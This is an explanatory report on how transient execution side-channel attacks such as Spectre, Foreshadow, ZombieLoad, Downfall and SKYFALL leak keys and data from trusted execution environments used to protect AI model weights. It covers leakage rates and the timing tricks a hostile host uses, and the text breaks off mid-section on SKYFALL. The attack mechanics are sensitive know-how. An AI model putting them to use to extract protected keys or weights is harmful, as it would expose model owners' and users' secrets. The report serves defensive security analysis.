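# Transient execution attacks on trusted execution environments that hold AI models, and the limits set by leakage rate

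## What is a trusted execution environment, and how does it hold a model?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that is meant to keep its contents secret from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. Cloud companies rent out computers with TEEs so that customers can process medical records, cryptographic keys and AI models on hardware they do not own. Transient execution attacks can break this secrecy by exploiting work that a processor starts and then discards, which can leave measurable traces of the data involved. Since 2018, researchers have used these attacks to read secrets out of TEEs, usually slowly. A large model's parameters (the learned numbers that make it up, also called weights) can take up terabytes, while the key that decrypts them is typically 32 bytes long. The leakage rate, the amount of data an attack recovers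 per second, therefore strongly affects what an attacker can steal.

Running a model in the cloud usually involves three parties, none of whom has reason to trust the others completely. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, identifies them as the model owner, the user who supplies data, and the service provider who runs the machines. The owner wants to hide the model's parameters and architecture from the user and the provider. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from the owner and the provider. The provider wants to be able to show that it can see neither the model nor the user's data. Pattern Labs also points to a report by RAND, an American research institute, that defines five security levels for model weights. For the top two, which should withstand attackers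 up to and including nation-states, RAND strongly recommends trusted execution environments where they are available.

### What the hardware guarantees

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but the data must be decrypted before a processor can compute on them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference (running a trained model) at the scale and speed that AI services need. The model's parameters therefore have to appear in plaintext somewhere, and a TEE restricts where that happens.

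The processor enforces the isolation. When software requests a memory address that belongs to a TEE, the processor checks whether the request comes from inside that TEE. If it doesn't, the software gets either nothing or ciphertext. This restriction applies even to the host, which is everything the operator runs outside the TEE, from the operating system to the hypervisor (the program that creates and schedules virtual machines). On an ordinary computer, the host can read any memory. A TEE also switches off the breakpoints, traces and counters that a debugger could use to watch the protected program.

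Memory encryption protects data that leave the processor chip. An encryption engine encrypts them on their way to the memory modules, and its key stays in the processor, so anyone who reads the modules directly finds ciphertext.

Attestation lets a remote party check that these protections are on. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software loaded into the TEE. It then uses an attestation key, which the manufacturer vouches for, to sign a report containing the hash, the processor's identity and the version of its microcode (low-level instructions that the manufacturer can update after sale). The remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The signed report is its only evidence that the machine is a genuine TEE running the agreed program, and anyone who steals an attestation key can forge such a report.

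The host still decides when the TEE runs, on which core and for how long, and it can shut the TEE down. The TEE's guarantee covers direct reading and tampering, but manufacturers have largely excluded side channels, which are unintended effects, such as timing, that let an observer infer a secret.

### Plaintext inside the chip

Memory encryption ends at the edge of the processor. Inside, the TEE's data sit in plaintext, because that is where the computing happens.

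The smallest stores are the registers, slots within a core that hold the values an instruction is working on. A register holds eight bytes for an ordinary number and up to 64 for vector instructions, which handle many numbers at once. The next level out consists of caches, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data in 64-byte lines, each with room for 32 two-byte parameters. Each core has a first-level cache of tens of kilobytes and a larger second-level one. Sistla's *Diamond Rapids* describes Intel's next server processor, in which the second-level caches sit with the cores and many cores share a last-level cache. Techzine's *Intel unveils Diamond Rapids* gives the size of that last-level cache as 1.28 gigabytes, for up to 256 cores. This is very large for a cache, but less than a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model.

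Caches are also the best-known source of side channels. A core fetches a value much faster from cache than from main memory, so an attacker who shares a cache with the victim can time its own memory accesses and work out which cache lines the victim has touched. This timing reveals only addresses. To learn the contents of memory, the attacker needs a way to make an address depend on a secret value, and transient execution can provide one.

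In a covert channel, a sender deliberately uses the same effect to transmit a message, choosing what to access so that the receiver can work out the message. Researchers often measure the speed of a covert channel to find the maximum rate at which data could leak. That rate is usually higher than an attack on an uncooperative victim achieves, so it is a poor guide to how quickly someone could steal a model.

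### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel brought Software Guard Extensions (SGX) to its PC processors in 2015. SGX creates enclaves, TEEs that protect part of one program. A developer puts the sensitive part of an application (say, the code that handles a password or a signing key) into the enclave and leaves the rest outside. An enclave can store data outside itself by encrypting them with a sealing key, which it derives from a secret in the processor. This design requires trust in only the processor and a small body of code, but splitting and adapting the program takes work. Enclave size was also limited at first, because early SGX processors set aside only about 128 megabytes of protected memory for all enclaves together. Server versions from 2021 raised that to hundreds of gigabytes.

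A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), built into its Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. AMD's is SEV-SNP, on its EPYC server processors. Intel says applications usually need no code changes to run under TDX. That suits AI well, because inference software comes with drivers and libraries and needs a lot of memory, and few people would want to split it up to fit an enclave.

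Confidential virtual machines are convenient but can be slower than ordinary ones. In *Confidential VMs Explained*, Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2025) tested them on fourth-generation EPYC and fifth-generation Xeon machines. They found that starting one could take more than twice as long as starting an ordinary virtual machine, and that heavy network traffic lost up to 60 percent of its speed. The owner also typically has to trust millions of lines of code, because the virtual machine contains a full operating system. Beneath the virtual machine, AMD's design relies on a separate security processor, and Intel's relies on software called the TDX module. Misono and colleagues traced 54 percent of the published vulnerabilities in the two technologies to firmware. These are ordinary programming faults, which can let an attacker in without any side channel.

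By 2026 the market had settled on trusted execution environments that protect a whole virtual machine. Intel had once told customers that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on its Xeon servers, but on 9 October 2026 it announced that it would. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Diamond Rapids will be the last generation with SGX, and Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s while it concentrates on TDX. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets this as a tacit admission, nine years on, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies. Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026) reports that Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Alibaba Cloud already sell TDX machines. It adds that TDX does not reproduce everything SGX did, so an organisation that used enclaves to attest one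 small component will have to redesign its protection around a whole virtual machine.

SGX will still be in use for some time. Diamond Rapids is due only in 2027 (Roach, 2026, *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*). TDX also relies on SGX for attestation. On the Intel servers in use today, the key that signs a TDX report sits in an SGX enclave called the quoting enclave. An attack that reads enclaves can therefore matter to a TDX customer who has never written an enclave.

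### One model, from storage to inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, which is within that range, takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or one terabyte if compressed to one byte per parameter.

The owner encrypts the parameters before uploading them, commonly with a data key that is itself encrypted with a second key. The ciphertext can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may copy it, and warn that someone could keep the copy until they find a way to decrypt it. An attacker who has the copy needs only the data key to recover all two terabytes of parameters. The program that will run in the TEE need not be secret, because it is a generic loader that contains no keys. It is better for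 the parties to let each other audit its source code and confirm that the compiled version matches.

Next the TEE has to obtain the key. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, work through this step on a TDX virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud. One of the three works for Intel, and the prototype uses Intel's services, but the pattern is general:

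1. The software in the TEE creates a fresh pair of keys. It keeps the private key and places the public one in a request for an attestation report.
2. A verification service checks the signed report and returns a token that confirms it.
3. The TEE sends the token to a key broker, which compares the values in it with the owner's policy: the right software, on up-to-date firmware and genuine hardware.
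4. If everything matches, the broker fetches the model's decryption key from a key management system, which applies a policy of its own. The broker encrypts ("wraps") the key so that only the holder of the private key from the first step can recover it.
5. The TEE unwraps the decryption key and uses it on the model.

The host relays all these messages but cannot read the keys in them. Bartock and colleagues qualify this by saying that the key stays hidden "under normal operation", on a platform whose owner has patched it and checked its attestation.

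Where the key management system runs affects how long keys spend inside the TEE. A cloud provider's own system is the most convenient, but the provider, or a thief with an administrator's account, can change the policy and decrypt the model without attacking the TEE. The owner can instead run the system on its own premises, but must then build it well. The third option is to run the key management system inside the TEE, which RAND's top two security levels effectively require. The key then never crosses the TEE's boundary, but it stays in the processor's protected memory for as long as the system runs.

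Once the TEE has the key, it decrypts the parameters block by block. It loads each block of ciphertext into a core's registers, decrypts it there and writes the result to memory. The memory is itself encrypted, so only the TEE can read the parameters as plaintext.

A model of this size runs on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which are separate chips with their own memory. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can form a TEE of their own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use one. In the first, only the GPU holds the key, and the central processor (CPU) passes along ciphertext that it cannot read. In the second, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the parameters, re-encrypts them under a key that it shares with the GPU, and sends them across. AnandP's *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* describes a newer Intel feature that builds such an encrypted link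 between a confidential virtual machine and a device such as a GPU. If the accelerator has no protection of its own, the operator can still attach it to the CPU's TEE, but data then cross to it unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this arrangement is not fully secure.

The choice matters a great deal for attacks on CPUs, because the parameters never appear in plaintext on the CPU in the first design, while in the second they all pass through it once each time the model loads. Our trillion parameters would need at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, spread over several servers, so the CPU in any one server might handle only a fraction of the parameters. The links between GPUs also need protection, a problem that Pattern Labs and Anthropic set aside.

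Once the model has loaded, the GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic, while the CPU's TEE decrypts each incoming prompt and encrypts each answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of the model produces intermediate values called activations. With 16,000 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations take up about 32 kilobytes per token. The following table assumes the two-TEE design.

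| Stage | What is in plaintext | Where it lies | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Nothing | – | 2 TB, all ciphertext |
| Attestation | Attestation key | Intel's quoting enclave or AMD's security processor | 32 to 48 bytes |
| Attestation | The TEE's fresh private key | CPU TEE | 1 to 2 KB |
| Key release | Wrapping key and model key | CPU TEE | 32 bytes each |
| Decryption | Parameters, block by block | Memory, caches and registers of the CPU TEE | 2 TB in total |
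| Transfer | Key shared with the GPU | CPU TEE and GPU | 32 bytes |
| Inference | Parameters | GPU memory | 2 TB |
| Inference | Intermediate values | GPU memory | Tens of KB per token and layer |
| Inference | Prompts and answers | CPU TEE, then GPU | A few KB per request |

A smaller model may run entirely on the CPU, as in the NIST prototype. Its parameters and intermediate values then pass through the CPU's caches and registers each time it processes a request.

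### Who the attacker is

A TEE is designed to protect its contents even if the host is malicious. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the machine it runs on, the network and the storage. The attacker could be a dishonest employee, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, or the provider itself. When the owner installs a model on a customer's premises, the customer controls the host and could also be the attacker.

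A hostile host can run its own program on the same core as the TEE and interrupt the TEE after every instruction, which is called single-stepping, to observe it at a chosen moment. It can delay installing a microcode update, though the attestation report will then show the old version. It can also restart the TEE repeatedly, and unless the owner notices the repeated requests for the key, each restart sends the same parameters through the same processor again.

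Another tenant is a weaker attacker than the host. It rents a virtual machine on the same hardware as the victim's, and the two may share the last-level cache, or even a core if the provider allows it. The tenant cannot schedule or interrupt the victim and has little control over which physical server runs its own machine. An attack that a tenant can carry out is more worrying because it requires only an account with the cloud provider, whereas an attack that needs the host's powers is possible only if someone has already broken into the host or an insider has turned malicious.

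Attackers with physical access form a separate class. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory modules and matched recurring ciphertext to the underlying plaintext. That attack works on encrypted traffic outside the chip and requires hardware and physical access to the server. Transient execution attacks need only software and target the plaintext inside the chip.

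## How does transient execution leak protected data?

A value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles to reach a processor core. To avoid sitting idle, the core starts later instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, even if earlier ones have not finished. This is called out-of-order execution. At a branch, the program's next step depends on some value. If that value has not arrived yet, the core predicts the outcome from past behaviour and continues along the predicted path, which is called speculative execution.

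Some of the early work turns out to be wrong. The core may have predicted the wrong path, or an earlier instruction may cause a fault, for example by requesting memory that the program has no permission to read. The core keeps the results of early work in a queue and makes them final in program order, only after every earlier instruction has succeeded. If an earlier instruction fails, the core discards everything queued behind it. The discarded instructions are called transient instructions, and the program continues as though they had never run.

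*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that when a core discards the results of transient instructions, it restores its registers and never writes those results to memory, but it leaves the instructions' changes to the caches in place. Another program can detect these changes by measuring speed, because the contents of a cache affect how fast a program runs. Designers had assumed that the changes were harmless because they do not affect what a program computes.

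### How one byte gets out

*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) breaks every attack of this kind into the same five phases. Suppose the secret is one byte of a key and its value is 84. A byte can have 256 values, so the attacker sets aside 256 places in its own memory, numbered from 0 to 255, each in a separate cache line.

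In the first phase, the attacker removes all 256 lines from the cache. In the second, the core reaches a trigger, an instruction that will eventually force it to discard the instructions that follow because of a wrong prediction or a fault. In the third, before the core detects the problem, it runs those transient instructions, which read the secret byte from a cache or buffer and use it as the number of the line to fetch. If the byte is 84, the core brings line 84 into the cache.

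In the fourth phase, the core detects the mistake and discards the transient instructions. The register that briefly held the secret returns to its earlier state, but line 84 stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 lines. Line 84 returns quickly, while the other 255 take longer because the core has to fetch them from main memory, so the attacker knows that the byte was 84. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) ran a harmless version of this test with the same value, and only line 84 returned quickly.

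In effect, the transient instructions are the sender of a covert channel and the timing program is the receiver. The last phase, in which the receiver checks cache lines, takes most of the time. Each check typically takes several hundred cycles, much longer than the transient instructions, and a byte sent all at once needs 256 checks. Lipp and colleagues found it more efficient to send one bit at a time, with the transient instructions fetching a single line only if the bit is 1. The attacker has to repeat the leak eight times to get a byte, but makes eight timed reads instead of 256.

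This method needs memory that both the transient instructions and the attacker can reach. That is easy to arrange when the transient instructions belong to the attacker's program. When they belong to the TEE's program, that program may share no memory with the attacker, who can instead use another measurement, Prime+Probe. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, lets the TEE's program run, and then checks which of that data the program's memory accesses have pushed out.

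Transient instructions can also leave traces outside the cache. For example, one can keep an arithmetic unit in the core busy, which delays another program that needs the same unit. Canella and colleagues criticise defences that block only one such channel, because transient instructions can still access the secret and an attacker can send it out through another channel.

### Spectre and Meltdown

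Transient execution attacks fall into two families, Spectre and Meltdown, named after the first two attacks published. They differ in how the transient instructions access the secret.

A Spectre-type attack exploits a wrong prediction that the processor makes while running the victim's own code. Suppose a program in a TEE keeps a list of 100 entries and lets outsiders request one by number. The program checks that the number is within the list before it reads the entry. An attacker makes many valid requests, until the processor predicts that the check will pass, and then requests entry 5,000. While the core waits for the length of the list to arrive from memory, it predicts that this request will pass too, and reads whatever lies 5,000 places along, which may be part of a key. If the program then reads from an address that depends on that value, the read leaves a trace of the value in the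 cache.

No hardware protection fails here, because the program is allowed to read its own key. The core merely reads it at a moment when the program's logic would not have allowed it. The attack works only if the victim's code contains a suitable sequence of instructions, but Kocher and colleagues showed how an attacker can widen the choice of sequences. Processors also predict the destinations of jumps, and an attacker can train that predictor to make the core jump transiently to any fragment of the victim's code that leaks data. Canella and colleagues list two more predictors that attackers can exploit, one that predicts where a function will return and one that predicts whether a read depends on an earlier write.

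Canella and colleagues found that an attacker can train the predictor from outside the enclave. Predictors identify a branch by only part of its address, so a program on the same core can train them by running its own branch whose address matches in that part. This gets around enclave systems that use attestation to make sure an enclave runs exactly once, which would otherwise prevent an attacker from training the predictor with repeated requests.

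Meltdown-type attacks exploit a delay in enforcing memory permissions. When a program tries to read protected memory, the core fetches the data and checks the permission at the same time, but it acts on a failed check only when the instruction reaches the front of the queue. On vulnerable processors, the core meanwhile passes the protected data to later instructions, which can leave a trace before the core discards them. The attacker writes those instructions, so the attack doesn't require a flaw or a usable code fragment in the victim's program. Lipp and colleagues used the original Meltdown to read the operating system kernel's memory from an ordinary program, which on many systems gave them access to nearly all the machine's physical memory.

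Spectre-type leaks are harder to eliminate than Meltdown-type leaks. A manufacturer can block the Meltdown type in new chips by having the core pass on a dummy value whenever a check will fail. AMD's designs already did something like this, and Lipp and colleagues could not reproduce Meltdown on the AMD processors they tried, although Canella and colleagues later found a narrower leak of the same type on AMD. Spectre worked on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. It comes from prediction itself, which a fast processor cannot easily do without.

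Meltdown in its original form also failed against enclaves. If a program outside an SGX enclave tries to read the enclave's memory, the processor returns a dummy value and raises no fault, so nothing secret reaches the transient instructions. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) showed that the host could get round this by causing a fault earlier. The host manages the page tables, which record where each four-kilobyte page of memory lies and whether it is available. If the host marks an enclave's page as unavailable, the processor raises a fault before it checks whether the page belongs to an enclave, but it still uses the address in the page table to look in the first-level cache and passes any data it finds there to the transient instructions.

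A Spectre attack depends on finding useful code fragments in the protected software, and a confidential virtual machine contains an entire operating system for an attacker to search. Carefully written software gives no protection against a Meltdown-type flaw. Van Bulck and colleagues could read an enclave's secrets without the enclave running any instructions.

### Data sampling

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses which address to read. In 2019, several groups published Meltdown-type attacks where the attacker cannot choose the address. *ZombieLoad* (Schwarz, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2019) calls its technique data sampling. The attacker gets whatever values the core happens to be loading at the time.

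These values come from small buffers that hold data moving between registers, caches and memory. Intel's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling* describes three kinds. Their arrangement matters because many processors run two instruction streams, called threads, on each core at once, and the threads may belong to programs that do not trust each other.

| Buffer | What passes through it | How two threads on one core use it |
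|---|---|---|
| Store buffer | Data that a program is writing to memory | Each has half, but entries change hands when one thread goes to sleep or wakes up |
| Fill buffers | Cache lines that were missing from the first-level cache | Both use all of them |
| Load ports | Values on their way into registers | Both use all of them |

A buffer entry keeps its old contents until new data overwrite them. An attacker can start a read that is bound to fault or that needs special handling inside the core. On a vulnerable processor, the core may briefly supply this read with old data from a buffer, even if another program put them there. The transient instructions that follow turn the data into a cache trace in the usual way. Schwarz and colleagues suspected that the core supplies the wrong data because it matches fill-buffer entries on only part of the address to save time, but the design is almost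 undocumented and they could neither prove nor disprove the idea.

Sampling produces a lot of useless data. Intel says that the buffers are much smaller than the first-level cache, so their contents change more often, and that an attacker may need to collect and analyse a large amount of data to find a secret. An attacker who wants a particular 32-byte key has to pick it out of everything else the core loads, such as text, counters and addresses.

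Schwarz and colleagues dealt with this by choosing when to sample instead of which address to read. They used ordinary side channels to find out when the victim was about to load the secret, and sampled only then. They could also filter out some of the noise within the transient instructions, before anything reached the cache. They argued that these additions make data sampling as well targeted as Meltdown. They demonstrated the attack between programs, between virtual machines and against SGX enclaves.

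The 2019 experiments found this leakage only on Intel processors, but *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) later reported an AMD version that targets SEV-SNP virtual machines. *SKYFALL* traces the problem to a shortcut in AMD's first-level cache. Each cache line can sit in one of several positions, and the core predicts which one from a short hash of the address before it has checked the full address. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can use one of its own addresses to select the position that holds data left behind by a protected virtual machine.

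### Why memory encryption does not help

SGX and SEV both encrypt a TEE's memory, but neither family of attacks has to break that encryption, because the data is unencrypted inside the chip. There, AMD labels each cached line with the number of the virtual machine that owns it, and the core is supposed to refuse requests from outside that virtual machine.

Inside the chip, secrecy depends on checks and labels, and transient execution leaks data before a check takes effect. The transient instructions receive the same plaintext that the TEE's own program would, so a longer encryption key or a stronger cipher would not prevent the leak.

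The host can even use SGX's encrypted paging to put secrets where an attack can read them. When protected memory runs short, SGX lets the host move enclave pages to ordinary memory in encrypted form. When the host orders a page back in, the processor decrypts it and loads the entire page into the first-level cache as plaintext. Van Bulck and colleagues used this feature to place any enclave page they chose in that cache, the only one their attack could read.

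### How a hostile host picks its moment

An attacker who controls the host has better timing tools than an ordinary program, because the host manages the TEE's memory and decides when the TEE runs.

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can use page faults to learn roughly where the victim is in its program. *CounterSEVeillance* (Gast, Weissteiner et al., 2025) describes how this works on SEV-SNP. The hypervisor keeps a set of page tables for each virtual machine and can withdraw permission for any page. The next time the virtual machine tries to use that page, it stops, and the processor reports the page to the hypervisor. By withdrawing permission for every page, the attacker gets a record of the pages the machine uses. This is very slow, but it reveals which pages hold the code of interest. The attacker can then restore all the other permissions and block only the execution of code on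 those pages. The victim runs at full speed until it reaches the blocked code, such as its decryption routine, and then stops.

But a page can hold around a thousand instructions, and a secret may be in a buffer for only a few of them. Single-stepping narrows the timing to one instruction. TEEs disable the built-in single-stepping that debuggers use, so attackers use the timer that an operating system normally uses to switch between programs. They set it to go off just after the TEE resumes. A processor handles interrupts only between instructions, so if the timing is right, the TEE completes exactly one instruction before control returns to the host.

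SGX-Step, a software framework released in 2017, first made single-stepping reliable for enclaves. *SEV-Step: A Single-Stepping Framework for AMD-SEV* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) counted 33 publications that had used SGX-Step and introduced an equivalent for AMD's confidential virtual machines. SEV-Step keeps the virtual machine paused after each step until the attacker has finished measuring.

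The interrupt does not always come at the right time. Gast and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the interrupt comes too early, the victim completes no instruction and the attacker tries again. If it comes at the right time, the victim completes one instruction. If it comes too late, the victim completes several, and the attacker may miss the intended moment. The host can make late interrupts less likely by fixing the processor's clock speed, reserving a core for the victim and finding the best timer setting in advance on the same hardware.

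Single-stepping can extract some secrets without transient execution. Wilke and colleagues recovered a disk encryption key from an SEV-SNP machine by watching its cache accesses during a single run. Gast and colleagues read the processor's performance counters after each step and extracted a 4,096-bit RSA private key from a fully patched system in under eight minutes. Both attacks worked because the victim's pattern of activity depended on the key. Programmers can avoid such patterns in cryptographic code, with some trade-offs. Transient execution attacks can read data directly, so they also threaten code that has no such pattern.

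When an interrupt stops an SGX enclave, the processor saves the enclave's registers to a page of enclave memory. The host can then bring that page into the first-level cache. Van Bulck and colleagues report that their attack, combined with SGX-Step, could read all of an enclave's memory and registers at any point in its execution. Keeping a key only in registers therefore does not protect it from such an attack.

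The host can also repeat the leak. A single attempt may fail, or the timing may give the wrong value, but reading the same byte many times and taking the most common answer removes most of these errors. Repetition can even make a very weak signal usable. AMD describes an attack called PowerHooK, in which the host makes a processor repeatedly replay the victim's code transiently while measuring power consumption. A single measurement is too imprecise, but the repetitions amplify the signal enough for the host to recover bytes of an encryption key.

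An attacker who needs 100 readings to be sure of one byte has a useful rate 100 times lower than the raw leakage rate. Repeated readings also require the secret to stay the same or to come back. A key is the same each time the program uses it, and a model's parameters are the same each time the model loads. A prompt that a user sends once gives the attacker fewer chances.

### What every leak needs

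An attack can work only if the processor has a suitable flaw that no update has closed and the attacker can run code close enough to the victim. The first-level cache and the buffers belong to a single core, so an attack on them has to run on the victim's core, either in the other thread or immediately after the victim stops. Unlike another tenant, a hostile host can arrange this at will. Once the attack is running on the right core, some flaws can be exploited without the host's privileges. Van Bulck and colleagues could run the basic form of their attack from an ordinary program, provided that the secret was already in the cache.

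Next, the transient instructions have to finish before the core discards them, and they must leave a trace clear enough to measure. Attackers can trade speed for accuracy. On one Xeon processor, Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at 466 KiB per second (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), but almost 12 percent of the results were wrong. A slower version of the attack read 137 KiB per second without errors.

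Above all, the secret has to be in the structure that leaks, in plaintext, at the moment when the transient instructions run. Lipp and colleagues measured how much its location matters for Meltdown:

| Where the data were | Average rate |
|---|---|
| First-level cache (Core i7-6700K) | 515 KiB per second |
| Last-level cache (Core i7-6700K) | 12 KiB per second |
| Main memory only (most systems) | Under 10 bytes per second |
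| Main memory, with tricks to bring the data closer in time | 3.2 KiB per second |

The flaw was the same in every case, but data farther from the core were more likely to arrive after the core had discarded the transient instructions. These rates were measured on ordinary computers without TEEs, and the researchers knew in advance what values they were reading, so the rates are a poor guide to how fast an attacker could extract data from an enclave. They do show that the same attack can be tens of thousands of times slower when the secret is farther from the core. Van Bulck and colleagues found that their attack on enclaves failed completely when the data were outside the first-level cache, because the data never reached the transient instructions.

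A first-level cache of tens of kilobytes can hold less than a ten-millionth of a two-terabyte model. An attacker who wants the parameters has to capture them in small pieces as they pass through the cache, and identify each piece. But the model's 32-byte decryption key fits into half a cache line. If the CPU's TEE decrypts the model, it needs that key for every block, so the key is in use inside a core throughout decryption.

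## What have these attacks taken from trusted execution environments, and how fast?

Researchers have mostly taken keys from TEEs. The speed of these attacks is harder to establish, because researchers usually try to show that they can obtain a particular secret rather than measure how fast they can do it. Most figures in bytes per second come from attacks on ordinary programs, operating systems and hypervisors. Until 2023, transient execution attacks on TEEs had succeeded only against Intel's enclaves. They succeeded against AMD's confidential virtual machines in 2026.

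### Intel's enclaves, 2018 to 2023

Spectre became public in January 2018, and by the end of February researchers at Ohio State University had applied it to SGX. In *SgxPectre*, Chen and colleagues trained the branch predictor from outside an enclave to leak the enclave's registers and memory. They found exploitable code fragments in Intel's development kit for SGX and in other common runtime libraries, so a developer could introduce the weakness just by using the standard tools. They recovered sealing keys and attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave.

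Foreshadow, the attack on Intel's first-level cache, followed that August. Van Bulck and colleagues used it to extract complete keys from the enclaves Intel supplies to run SGX. They verified the keys by launching enclaves that Intel had not approved and by forging attestation reports. Foreshadow gave the attacker more control than any other attack on SGX because it could read a chosen address in an enclave that was not running.

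Intel closed that route, but in 2019 ZombieLoad leaked data through the fill buffers instead. Schwarz and colleagues used it to recover an enclave's sealing key. In their speed tests, which ran between ordinary programs on one core rather than against an enclave, the variants leaked roughly 5 to 40 kilobytes per second. The fastest variant made almost no errors, but the slower ones returned a noticeable share of wrong values. These rates count every correct sample of a value the researchers had chosen.

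Load Value Injection, published in March 2020, reversed the direction of earlier attacks by feeding the attacker's data into the enclave. The attacker first places a value in one of the core's buffers. The host then uses the page tables to make one of the enclave's reads fault. On a vulnerable processor, the core briefly gives the enclave the attacker's value instead of the one it requested, and the enclave's next instructions act on it. For example, if they use the value as an address, the enclave transiently reads whatever the attacker pointed to, and later instructions can leave a trace of it in the cache.

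This combines the two families of attack. It exploits a Meltdown-type flaw, but the victim's own instructions leak the secret, as in Spectre. SGX was the main target because a hostile host can make an enclave's reads fault at will, which an ordinary program cannot easily do to another program. The speed depends on which instructions follow the faulting read, so a rate measured on one enclave would be a poor guide to the rate on another.

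The last large attack on SGX was Downfall, which Daniel Moghimi published in August 2023. It exploits "gather", an instruction that loads values from scattered places in memory into one vector register. While gather runs, affected Intel processors can transiently pass on old data from an internal store of vector registers, including data that belonged to another program, another virtual machine or an enclave. Leaks from vector registers matter because programs use these registers for bulk copying, and the processor's built-in AES encryption instructions keep their keys there.

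Moghimi tested key theft against OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running as another user's ordinary program. Across 100 different keys of each length, the first attempt recovered every 128-bit key and 86 percent of the 256-bit keys. Each attempt took about ten seconds. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so a successful attempt recovered about three bytes of the key per second, whatever the attack's raw sampling rate.

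### The Transient Scheduler Attacks on AMD

The 2019 experiments found none of this data sampling on AMD's processors, but an automated search later found some. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) describes the search tool, which runs random programs on a processor and looks for information that crosses a boundary it should not cross. In one kind of test, the victim's code runs in one virtual machine and the attacker's in another. The tool runs the same pair of programs repeatedly, changing only the victim's data. If the attacker's measurements also change, beyond what the processor is known to reveal, there is a leak.

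The researchers tried six processors, three from Intel and three from AMD, in 304 test campaigns that took 88 machine-days and more than 20 billion measurements. They rediscovered Meltdown, Foreshadow and the 2019 data-sampling flaws wherever they expected to. They also found four new leaks. Two of these expose only values that the manufacturers do not consider sensitive. The other two, both on a chip of AMD's Zen 4 generation, expose data:

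- One virtual machine could read memory belonging to another, a bit at a time, provided that the victim had recently used the data and they were still in the cache. The attacker could choose which bit to read.
- An ordinary program could read bits from roughly the last 32 values that the operating system's kernel had written to memory.

AMD learned of the leaks in June 2024 and published them in July 2025 as Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA). TSA-L1 reads the first-level cache, and TSA-SQ reads the queue of pending writes.

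The cause is a timing error that AMD calls a false completion. The core treats a read as finished before the right data have arrived, and briefly passes invalid data to the instructions waiting for the result. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) gives the example of a read that matches an earlier write whose data are not ready yet. The invalid data can be left over from another program.

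So far this resembles ZombieLoad, but the usual way of extracting the secret does not work. According to AMD's account in The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), a read or write that receives the invalid data does not attempt a fetch or change the cache. It does have a small effect on the timing of other instructions. Oleksenko and colleagues made that effect visible by setting up a race inside the core. The outcome depended on one bit of the victim's data and determined whether a particular cache line changed.

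Each race leaks only one bit, compared with a byte per attempt, and the timing differences are small enough for ordinary noise to hide them. The search tool first measured each input 15 times, and took up to 320 measurements before it reported a leak. Oleksenko and colleagues built the tool to find leaks, and their evaluation gives the speed of that search. The tool made between 800 and 4,500 measurements per second and found 85 percent of the leaks within an hour. An attacker who already knows where the flaw is would do better, but these figures don't show by how much.

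AMD says that TSA-L1 does not leak between two threads running simultaneously on one core, because the threads do not share the structure involved. The attacker has to take turns with the victim on the same core, which a host can arrange. The 2025 tests used ordinary virtual machines, where the host is trusted, so they did not show whether a host could use the same flaw against a virtual machine that SEV-SNP protects.

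### SKYFALL

In November 2026 a team from ETH Zurich and Google showed that *SKYFALL*, an attack that builds on TSA, can take data from confidential virtual machines on AMD's EPYC server processors. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor.

SKYFALL exploits collisions between micro-tags, AMD's name for the short address hashes that the first-level cache uses to guess where a line is stored. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor must translate into physical addresses, the actual locations in the memory modules. Translation takes time, so the cache starts looking before the translation is finished, using the micro-tag of the virtual address as a hint.

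Until SKYFALL, attacks of this type had used micro-tags made from virtual addresses, so they could reach only data that some program had accessed through a virtual address. The ETH Zurich and Google team found that the processor also makes micro-tags from physical addresses when it executes certain privileged instructions, and from internal addresses when it uses its own memory. Data that no program ever accesses through a virtual address therefore get a micro-tag too. An attacker can pick one of its own virtual addresses with the same micro-tag, read from it, and briefly receive the protected data through a false completion.

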